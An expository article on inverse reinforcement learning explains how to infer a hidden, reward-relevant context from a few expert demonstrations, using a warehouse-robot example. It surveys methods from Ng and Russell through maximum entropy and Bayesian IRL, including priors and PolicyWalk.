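# Inferring Hidden, Reward-Relevant Context from a Few Expert Demonstrations, and How This Relates to Inverse Reinforcement Learning

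## What a few demonstrations can reveal about a hidden context

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring someone's goals or priorities from a record of their behaviour. The record usually contains their actions but not their reasons. For example, a warehouse robot can carry packages to a loading bay by a fast route across a smooth stretch of floor or a slow route around it. Its software has a recording of an experienced operator taking the slow route. Nobody wrote down whether the floor is a caution zone, where avoiding a slip matters more than saving a minute, or an ordinary floor on which the operator, for once, chose badly. How much evidence for a caution zone does one such recording provide, and how much do two?

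Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, simulated a warehouse of this kind. The first priority is quick delivery in normal operation, avoiding damage from slips on slippery tiles, and keeping out of people's way in narrow corridors where they work. Each of these conditions is a context, meaning a factor hidden from the learner that determines what earns a reward or how to interpret the rewards. The expert, meaning the person or program whose behaviour the learner observes, was simulated and knew which context applied where. The learner observed ten of its trips.

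Such inferences also matter more broadly to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) opens with three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: an AI's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and what people do is its ultimate source of information about them. A system built on these principles has reason to keep observing people and revising its estimate of their preferences, whereas a system given the wrong objective would keep pursuing it.

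### How the expert chooses

A learner can use a recording as evidence only if it has a description of the task and a model of how a competent person acts in it. The usual description is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a paper that dates from 2016, gives a compact definition. An MDP has a set of states (here, where the robot is and whether it carries a package) and a set of actions available in each state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action. The process is "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function scores states or actions, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step into the future. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is one recorded trajectory, a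 sequence of states with the action that the expert took in each.

Rewards arrive over time, so the score for a single step is a poor guide to whether the step was wise. The useful quantity is the Q-value, the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the best total obtainable from there.

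Some made-up numbers give the two routes their Q-values. Suppose that a delivery earns 5 points, each minute costs 1, and discounting makes no difference over so short a trip. The fast route takes three minutes and the slow one four, so in normal operation their Q-values are 2 and 1. In a caution zone the fast route also costs 2 points in expected slip damage, which brings it down to 0 and leaves the slow route at 1. (Rustagi and colleagues rank their objectives strictly and do not trade them off in points. Points make the arithmetic easier.)

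A perfect expert would take the fast route in normal operation and the slow one in a caution zone, every time. It is risky for a learner to assume this. One careless fast trip through a real caution zone would have probability zero under the true context, and the learner would rule that context out for good. The common remedy is the noisily rational expert, also called Boltzmann-rational, who usually picks the better action and errs less often when the error would cost more:

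P(a | s, c) = exp(β Q(s, a, c)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, c))

Here c is the context, β is the rationality coefficient, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in state s. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimal.

The exponential form follows if the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values, whatever other actions are available, and better actions are always more likely. For any three actions, the odds of the first over the second, times the odds of the second over the third, must equal the odds of the first over the third. Adding differences in Q-value must therefore correspond to multiplying odds, and only an exponential meets both conditions. The argument goes back to Duncan Luce's 1959 work on choice, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) builds on it to cover decisions that unfold over many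 steps.

Most IRL algorithms assume one of three expert models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024): a perfectly optimal expert, a noisily rational one, or one that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, for a Bayesian learner, each model just supplies a different likelihood. This makes the models easy to swap, but it doesn't help the learner determine which one is right.

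### What "context" can mean

Researchers use the word in at least three ways, and a method that suits one of them can fail on another.

Sometimes the context stays fixed for a whole task. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, treat it as a hidden static parameter on which both the dynamics and the rewards can depend. Their main example is a website visitor whose age or location affects every click and does not change during the visit. Adding such a feature to the state would split the state space into parts with no transitions between them, so they prefer a family of MDPs, one for each context. A goal is the simplest context of this kind. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, observe that many useful tasks can each be summarized by a single goal state, and they infer that state from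 one demonstration.

In the warehouse, the priorities change as the robot moves, so Rustagi and colleagues use a table that assigns a context to each state. Their other example is a car that should put travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy part of town, and a smooth surface first in a construction zone. Inferring these contexts is much harder than inferring a fixed goal, because the same evidence is spread across many contexts. Fifty recorded actions all provide evidence about a fixed goal, but if they come from fifty states with separate contexts, the learner has only one action from which to infer each context, unless it assumes that neighbouring states tend to share one.

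The word can also refer to who can see the context, however long it lasts. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. The dataset omits blood pressure, so someone using conventional IRL might conclude that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors act suboptimally. The data are equally consistent with all the doctors choosing well, using information missing from the dataset. Which explanation to prefer depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data collection.

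The warehouse operator also knows something that the robot's software does not, so this use overlaps with the other two. The distinctive difficulty arises when the learner must act without the missing information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns fruit picking from people. They can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot has only a camera. When in doubt, it should turn the fruit around to see the other side, but people never demonstrate this because they don't need to. In the paper's formal model, the hidden context changes how the world responds to actions but not the reward. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) combines the uses by allowing a context that drifts over time, is never observed by the planner, and may affect both the dynamics and the rewards.

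### Bayes' rule for a list of contexts

Suppose now that the learner has a finite list of possible contexts and that one of them held throughout the demonstrations D. The prior P(c) is the learner's belief in context c before seeing any of them. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded actions if c were true. Under the noisily rational model the expert's choices are independent of each other once the context is given, so this probability is a product with one factor for each step. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the belief after the demonstrations:

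P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × Π P(a | s, c)

The product runs over all recorded state-action pairs, and ∝ means that the learner rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Applying the same rule to reward functions instead of contexts gives Bayesian IRL, of which context inference is a special case. Bayesian IRL has the added difficulty that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

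The full probability of a demonstration also includes the probability of each transition from one state to the next. Bajgar and colleagues omit these transition probabilities because they are the same under every reward function and cancel. This works as long as the context affects only the rewards. If a caution zone also made the wheels slide, each slide would be evidence about the context, and a learner that omitted the transition probabilities would miss that evidence.

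*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to devices that a person and a program steer together, where the person's goal is unknown. The paper replaces Q-values with a measure of how far each movement of the controls departs from the best one for a given goal. The program starts with every goal equally likely and updates the probabilities after each movement. It then decides how much to help based on the whole distribution rather than only the most likely goal, so it can hold back while the goal is uncertain.

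With two contexts, taking logarithms makes the adding explicit. Write c₁ for the caution zone and c₀ for normal operation:

log [P(c₁ | D) / P(c₀ | D)] = log [P(c₁) / P(c₀)] + Σ log [P(a | s, c₁) / P(a | s, c₀)]

The log-odds after the demonstrations equal the log-odds before them plus one term for every recorded step. A positive term moves belief towards the caution zone and a negative term moves it away. The order of the steps does not affect the result.

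### The two routes worked through

The following calculation is an illustration and reports no experiment. Let β be 2, with the Q-values from above: 2 for fast and 1 for slow in normal operation, 0 for fast and 1 for slow in a caution zone. In normal operation the probability of the slow route is

exp(2 × 1) / [exp(2 × 2) + exp(2 × 1)] = 7.39 / (54.60 + 7.39) = 0.12

and in a caution zone it is

exp(2 × 1) / [exp(2 × 0) + exp(2 × 1)] = 7.39 / (1 + 7.39) = 0.88

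A slow trip is therefore 7.4 times as likely in a caution zone as in normal operation. Suppose one floor in five is a caution zone, so the prior probability is 0.2 and the prior odds are 0.25. One slow trip multiplies the odds by 7.4, to 1.85, a probability of 0.65. A second slow trip on the same floor raises the odds to 13.6 and the probability to 0.93. In log odds, the learner starts at −1.39, and each slow trip adds 2. A fast trip subtracts 2, so one slow trip and one fast trip leave the probability at 0.2.

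Two recordings, then, are enough to turn an unlikely hypothesis into a strong favourite. But the figure of 0.93 owes as much to the assumptions as to the operator. Had caution zones been rare, with a prior of 0.01, the same two trips would have brought the probability to only 0.36. The rationality coefficient matters even more, as the same calculation shows for three values of β with the prior back at 0.2:

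| β | P(slow) in normal operation | P(slow) in a caution zone | Ratio | Belief in caution after one slow choice | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 | 0.97 | 0.9998 |

Pushing the belief past 0.9 would take eight slow trips in a row at β = 0.5, but only one at β = 5. The trips themselves are little help in choosing β because, as Pitis observes, only the product of β and the scale of the rewards can be inferred from choices. Doubling every Q-value and halving β leaves every probability the same. Here the points are fixed in advance, so someone has to supply β from outside knowledge of how reliable the operator is, and if β is too high, the learner will become sure too soon.

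### Steps that say nothing about the context

Most steps in a real recording are less informative than the choice of route. For example, before the fork, the operator drives down an aisle where going forward is worth 3 and turning back is worth 1, both in a caution zone and in normal operation. The noisily rational operator goes forward with probability 0.98 in both contexts, so the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the step adds nothing to the log-odds. A hundred such steps also add nothing, so the length of a demonstration is a bad measure of how much the learner can infer from it.

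This holds exactly only if the margins are equal. If going forward beat turning back by 2 points in a caution zone but by only 1 in normal operation, the probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.88, and each step forward would add about 0.11. About eighteen such steps would then count as much as one slow choice at the fork. A context that lowered the value of every action by the same amount would not change the operator's behaviour, since the formula depends only on differences between Q-values.

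Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give a kitchen example of the same problem, in which someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both begin by mixing batter. They call a state a critical decision point if different goals would lead to different next actions there, and they score each state by adding up how much the action probabilities differ between each pair of goals. The fork between the two routes is such a point, unlike the aisle before it.

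A fork that separates two contexts may not separate a third. For example, the worker zone could have the same Q-values as the caution zone, 0 for the fast route and 1 for the slow route, because its fast route runs through a corridor full of people. If the learner's list includes all three contexts, with priors of 0.6 for normal operation and 0.2 for each of the others, two slow trips raise the caution zone and the worker zone to 0.49 each. Further slow trips would push the probability of normal operation toward zero but would never separate the other two. If the list left out the worker zone, all of that belief would go to the caution zone, and nothing in the calculation would indicate a problem.

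The list of actions can also distort the answer. The softmax formula treats every action as a separate alternative, even when some are near-copies. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good replies from a language model, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula assigns those ten about 91% of the probability. Suppose a programmer lists the slow route twice, once along the left side of the aisle and once along the right. The warehouse hasn't changed, but a slow trip is now only 4.4 times as likely in a caution zone, so one such trip raises the belief from 0.2 to 0.52 instead of 0.65.

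The formula also assumes that the operator's choices are independent once the context is given. If an operator took the slow route on Monday for a good reason and again on Tuesday out of habit, the two choices amount to one piece of evidence, but the formula treats them as two and gives 0.93.

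## Recovering a single reward function from behaviour (1998 to 2008)

The two-route calculation began with a short list of contexts and a reward function for each, but often nobody has written down a reward function. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for that case. The learner has a record of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, a record of what the agent could sense, and a model of the physical environment, and must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one application Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, which is hard to specify by hand.

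Control engineers had been working on a closely related problem since the 1960s. Optimal control starts from a cost function and a machine's dynamics and finds the controller that minimises the cost. Inverse optimal control, which *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) traces to Rudolf Kalman in 1964, infers the cost function from an observed controller. In the classic version, the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) splits this version into two steps, first determining whether any quadratic cost would produce the observed controller and then reconstructing the cost. Some controllers are not optimal for any quadratic cost, whereas in Russell's version every policy is optimal for some reward function, which causes most of the difficulty.

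### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest case, there are finitely many states, rewards depend only on the state, and the learner knows the expert's action in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes the expert's action in each state, Pₐ the same table for some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The long-run values V of the states under the expert's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix.

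The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to better states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the standard optimality condition. The reward for the current state drops out of the comparison because it is the same whichever action the expert takes. What remains is P₁V ≥ PₐV, or, with V written out:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

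If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy, so anything the agent does is optimal. Russell had already noticed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

A reward of zero everywhere is only the most obvious unwanted solution. In a simplified warehouse, the fork leads to one of two squares, smooth floor or detour, and both lead on to the loading bay. The expert always takes the detour, so the inequality at the fork reduces to R(detour) ≥ R(smooth). Elsewhere the expert has no choice, so the inequality adds no constraint. Rewards of 1 for the detour and 0 for the smooth floor satisfy it, and so do −50 and −60. A reward function that penalises reaching the loading bay can also satisfy it, because the expert had no way to avoid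 the bay.

Ng and Russell added two heuristics to choose among the solutions, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the intuition behind them. The first favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a large margin. It needs a cap on the size of the rewards, since otherwise multiplying them all by ten would always look like an improvement. The second favours small rewards by penalising their absolute values, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can then find the best reward function efficiently.

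In the stripped-down warehouse, with a cap of 1 and a light penalty, the detour gets 1, the smooth floor gets −1 and the loading bay gets 0. A heavy enough penalty makes all the rewards zero again. The operator's behaviour determines which square scores higher, but the cap determines by how much, and the penalty reduces the reward for delivery to zero. The heuristics are in effect assumptions about which rewards are plausible. Bayesian methods can express these assumptions as a prior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) later combined prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

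When the experts are human, the learner usually has a set of their trajectories rather than a complete policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles this by repeatedly adjusting the reward so that the expert outscores a growing collection of other policies. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as neither very practical nor efficient, but an important first step.

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

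Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They could, however, list what matters, such as collisions and the choice of lane. They therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their unknown weights. The total reward that a policy π can expect is then

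value of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every possible w, because a policy's value is the sum of its feature expectations weighted by w. So a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, even if it never learns what that function is. If the match is only approximate, with the two vectors within a distance ε of each other, the values differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

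The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Once the widest margin has shrunk to ε, some mixture of the collected policies, which picks one at random before each trip and follows it throughout, matches the expert to within ε. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights at each round as a classifier that tells the expert apart from the learner's attempts so far. This is a fair description, and it explains why the weights need not resemble the true reward.

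Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many expert trajectories, m, are sufficient:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. With 15 features, a 5% chance of failure and a permitted loss of one tenth of the largest possible total reward, the formula requires about 19,000 trajectories. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the experiments needed far fewer.

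In a driving simulator with 15 features, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. One style avoided collisions and kept to the right where possible, while another hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm produced a set of policies from each recording, and the researchers picked one by inspection. The chosen policies reproduced every style, at least qualitatively. In the style that hit cars on purpose, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy. There was no true reward to score the results against. Each style is a context in the sense used here, but the learner did not have to infer the context because it received the styles separately.

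The learned weights mostly made sense, though Abbeel and Ng's theory gives no guarantees about them. One style was to drive in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. Its weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. These weights rank driving off the road above driving in the left or right lane, which nothing in the style implies.

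### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves a second ambiguity, since many mixtures of policies can have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it by choosing, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average feature counts, the one with the highest entropy. This is the most spread-out distribution, which favours no trajectory more than the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

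P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a trajectory, f_ζ its feature totals, θ the reward weights, and Z(θ) the sum of the numerators over all trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. For uncertain outcomes the 2008 paper uses an approximation that also multiplies in the transition probabilities.

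Learning means finding the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, which tells the learner which way to move each weight, is simple:

gradient = expert's average feature counts − model's expected feature counts

If the operator crosses smooth floor on 10% of trips and the current model predicts 50%, the gradient for that feature is −0.4. The feature's weight therefore goes down, which lowers the prediction until it matches the observed 10%. When each action has a certain outcome, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. Computing the model's expected counts by listing every path would take too long, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the possible endpoints to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.

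This maximum entropy model of the expert differs from the noisily rational one, which makes a separate choice at each state. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch of road, the noisily rational driver takes each option at the first junction half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. On the return trip the percentages can change, though the roads are the same. Maximum entropy gives each route a third in both directions, which is an improvement if the routes are really distinct. But if two of them differ by a single block, giving the pair two thirds of the probability seems wrong. This is the near-copy problem that Pitis describes for actions, except that it now occurs with whole routes.

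The test was large for its time. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible moves between them, with 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After discarding about 30% of some 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

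| Model | Share of distance matching the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisily rational, better of two versions | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning (2006) finds a reward that makes the demonstrated routes clearly better than any alternative, but it works poorly when drivers are imperfect. Maximum entropy outperformed the noisily rational model by a statistically significant margin, but only by about one percentage point in distance. Most of the gain over the travel-time baseline came from learning a reward at all.

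The same model can infer a hidden destination from a partly completed trip. Ziebart and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to five possible destinations. In their example, a taxi is heading west, which makes the three eastern destinations improbable. Its route fits the two western ones almost equally well, so their relative probabilities depend mostly on the prior.

According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), many current IRL methods are still based on maximum entropy, and some of its successors replace hand-picked features with neural networks.

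### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning is a simpler approach that learns a policy without inferring a reward. It treats the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as correct answers, and fits the policy directly. IRL first infers a reward and then, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, trains a policy to be optimal for it. This usually requires a model or simulator of the environment and much more computation.

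Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with behavioural cloning on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, in which a few of 64 regions carried rewards. One cloning method copied the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. IRL came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, while this method needed far more. Two other cloning methods learned one rule per region. They did better than the first method when there were few trajectories, but never reached the expert's level because a single rule for a whole region is too crude. The comparison favoured IRL, which was given a model of how the grid worked and features that matched the rewarded regions exactly.

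The taxi data support the same conclusion. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, compared maximum entropy IRL with models that predict a driver's next turn from the current road and the destination. Those models matched about 62% of the distance drivers travelled, against 82.6% for maximum entropy IRL. Some of this gap is due to information about congestion, accidents and time of day that the researchers had added to their own model. But planning the fastest route, without learning from drivers' choices, matched 72.5%, so planning towards the destination accounts for about half the gap.

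The stronger argument for recovering a reward function is that it can still apply when the environment changes. If someone blocks the warehouse detour, a cloned policy may keep steering towards it, while a robot with a reward function can plan a new route. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note that even a small change in how reliably actions work can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward function intact.

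But this holds only if the recovered reward is right about what matters in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, warn that rewards which explain the same demonstrations can lead to different policies elsewhere. In the stripped-down warehouse, Ng and Russell's heuristics gave the detour 1 point and the loading bay 0. If the robot could stand still, its best plan would be to stay on the detour and collect a point at every step, without ever delivering anything. Similarly, a car using the simulator's lane weights would drive onto the verge if the middle lane were closed.

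A test in the original environment would miss both failures. Arora and Doshi recommend judging a recovered reward by how much value the resulting policy loses under the true reward, because two quite different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. That loss could be zero in the old warehouse but large in the new one. Measuring it also requires the true reward, which researchers have only in tests they construct.

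### One reward and no margin of error

All these methods normally fit one reward function to all the data. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, learned a single set of weights for 25 drivers. If the expert's priorities depend on a context that the features leave out, pooling the data can produce a learner that passes the matching test and still does badly. Suppose half the floors are caution zones, and the operator takes the fast route on ordinary floors and the slow one in caution zones. With the points used earlier, these trips are worth 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. If the features count only minutes and crossings of smooth floor, a robot that chooses its route by coin toss matches the operator's averages exactly. But its trips are worth only 1 on average, because it takes the wrong route half the time.

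A single recovered reward function also comes without a measure of confidence. Abbeel and Ng's formula depends on the number of demonstrations, but it bounds the loss of performance and doesn't show which rewards remain plausible. More recent work, such as *Offline Inverse RL* by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't show how probable each reward in the set is.

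Suppose an operator takes the slow route on nine trips out of ten. The maximum entropy fit gives the slow route a reward 2.2 higher than the fast one, because the odds are 9 to 1 and e^2.2 is about 9. Nine hundred slow trips out of a thousand give the same 2.2, so the two datasets cannot be distinguished from the fitted rewards. With two slow trips out of two, the best fit makes the slow route certain, which requires an infinite difference in reward unless the learner penalises large weights. In the earlier calculation, the same two trips raised the probability of a caution zone to 0.93.

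## A probability distribution over reward functions (2007 onward)

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every possible reward function, so it can distinguish nine slow trips out of ten from nine hundred out of a thousand. With a flat prior on the difference in reward between the two routes and a rationality coefficient β of 1, the most probable difference is 2.2 in both cases, as in the maximum entropy fit. But the posterior's standard deviation is about 1.3 after ten trips and 0.1 after a thousand.

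Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007 with an example that has four states and two actions. The expert takes the first action in every state. In state s₁, this action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. Every other transition is deterministic. A high reward at s₁ would explain why the expert keeps returning there, but so would a high reward at s₂ or s₃, since s₁ leads to both. The behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations.

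Their model makes two assumptions about the expert. The expert tries to maximise total reward and is not exploring, and the expert's policy stays the same over time. The steps are then independent once the reward function R is given, and the likelihood has the same form as for a list of contexts, with R in place of c:

P(D | R) = Π exp(β Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′, R))

Q* is the Q-value under the best policy for R. The likelihood is a product over separate steps, so the demonstrations can be fragments or even non-consecutive steps, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

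The 2007 paper treats the denominator as a constant and drops it, although it depends on R. If γ is 0.9 and every reward goes up by 1, all Q-values rise by 10 and the expert's choices stay the same. Without the denominator, however, each recorded step is treated as e^(10β) times more probable. More recent versions, including that of Bajgar and colleagues, keep the denominator.

### What each prior assumes

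A prior over reward functions has to say something about every state, including those the expert never visited. Ramachandran and Amir proposed five.

| Prior | Density | Belief about the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | constant from −Rmax to Rmax | Any reward in the range is as likely as any other |
| Gaussian | ∝ exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most are near zero and large ones are very rare |
| Laplace | ∝ exp(−abs(r)/2σ) | Most are near zero, with an occasional large one |
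| Beta | ∝ 1/√(x(1−x)), where x = r/Rmax | Each is near the bottom or the top of the range |
| Ising | ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)) | Neighbouring states have related rewards |

The first four priors treat the reward of each state as a separate draw. The Gaussian and Laplace priors have similar shapes but can rank the same reward functions differently. Suppose the operator's behaviour would fit equally well with one square worth 2 or two squares worth 1 each. The Laplace prior depends on the sum of the absolute values, which is 2 in both cases, so it gives them the same density. The Gaussian prior depends on the sum of the squared values, which is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it gives the second a higher density.

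Ramachandran and Amir intended the Beta prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. But the density they give is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A Beta distribution with more weight on low rewards would match their description better.

The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. Its first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and with the signs as printed, J must be negative for the prior to favour matching rewards in neighbouring states. If J is −0.5, H is 0, and two adjacent squares each have a reward of 1 or −1, a matching pair is e^0.5 / e^−0.5, or about 2.7, times as probable as a mismatched one. Evidence that one square is bad then also lowers the estimated reward of the next. A learner that must infer a separate context for each state needs some assumption like this.

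Lazzati and Metelli show that the uniform prior, which looks like the safest of the five for a learner with no prior knowledge, still favours some policies over others. For example, suppose a robot can go left to square L, or right to a junction from which it can reach square M or square N. If the three squares have independent uniform rewards and nothing else matters, going right is best whenever M or N has the highest reward, which has probability 2/3. The learner therefore starts out expecting the expert to go right, before seeing any data. They construct priors that make every policy equally likely in advance, and derive a formula for the resulting average reward. Whether these priors are better than the uniform one depends on the problem. In the example, favouring the junction seems reasonable because it offers two chances of a good square.

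### The average reward and the most probable one

A robot needs a single policy to act, so the learner must reduce the distribution to one choice. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in the rewards, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Another option is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable reward function.

Ramachandran and Amir state, without proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. It is easy to see how the prior matches Ng and Russell's penalty, because the logarithm of the Laplace density falls in proportion to the absolute value of the reward, which is the quantity they penalize. Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin takes the place of the likelihood.

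Ramachandran and Amir recommend choosing the policy that is best for the mean reward function. Their argument uses the same equation for long-run values as Ng and Russell's, V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P holds the transition probabilities under the policy. For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the rewards, so its average over the distribution of reward functions equals its value under the mean reward function. The policy that is best for the mean reward function therefore has the highest expected value in every state. It also minimises the expected loss, where the loss is the gap between the value of the robot's policy and the value of the best policy for the true reward, because the robot's choice of policy doesn't affect the latter value. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same result to environments with different transition probabilities, which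 matters if the robot has to work somewhere new.

In the two-route example, the probability of a caution zone was 0.65 after one slow trip. The fast route is worth 0 in a caution zone and 2 otherwise, and the slow route is worth 1 either way. The fast route therefore averages 0.7, so the robot should take the slow one. Before the trip, when the probability was 0.2, the fast route averaged 1.6 and was the better choice.

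Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem slightly too broadly. They state it for every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses in different states into one number, but the proof works only for the plain sum. Under other norms, it also matters whether losses in different states tend to occur together, and another policy can do better.

Minimising the expected loss is also not always the right aim. Bajgar and colleagues describe a grid in which a robot knows the reward of every square but one, and a single demonstration leaves that square's reward uncertain. Under the average reward, cutting through the unknown square is worth 8.0 and going around it 5.2, so the robot cuts through. If the robot instead values the square at its mean minus two standard deviations, cutting through is worth only 2.7, so the robot goes around.

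### PolicyWalk

Even with a uniform prior, nobody has a formula for the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that spends time at each point in proportion to its probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors, each of which lists one reward per state:

1. Start at a random reward vector and compute the best policy for it.
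2. Pick a neighbouring vector at random and work out the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards. This is cheap, because they are linear in the rewards.
3. If some action now beats the policy's choice in some state, update the policy, starting from the old one. It usually needs only a few changes.
4. Move to the new vector if it is more probable than the current one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a vector half as probable gets accepted half the time. Then return to step 2.

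The average of the visited vectors estimates the posterior mean. The walk uses only ratios of probabilities, so it doesn't require the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior on N states, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only as N² log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. The proof requires the maximum reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. With β fixed, this amounts to assuming a much noisier expert, although they call it harmless because the learner can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the best policy. Raising β to compensate for the smaller rewards makes the bound grow exponentially with N. The theorem is therefore weak support for using PolicyWalk on large problems with a reliable expert.

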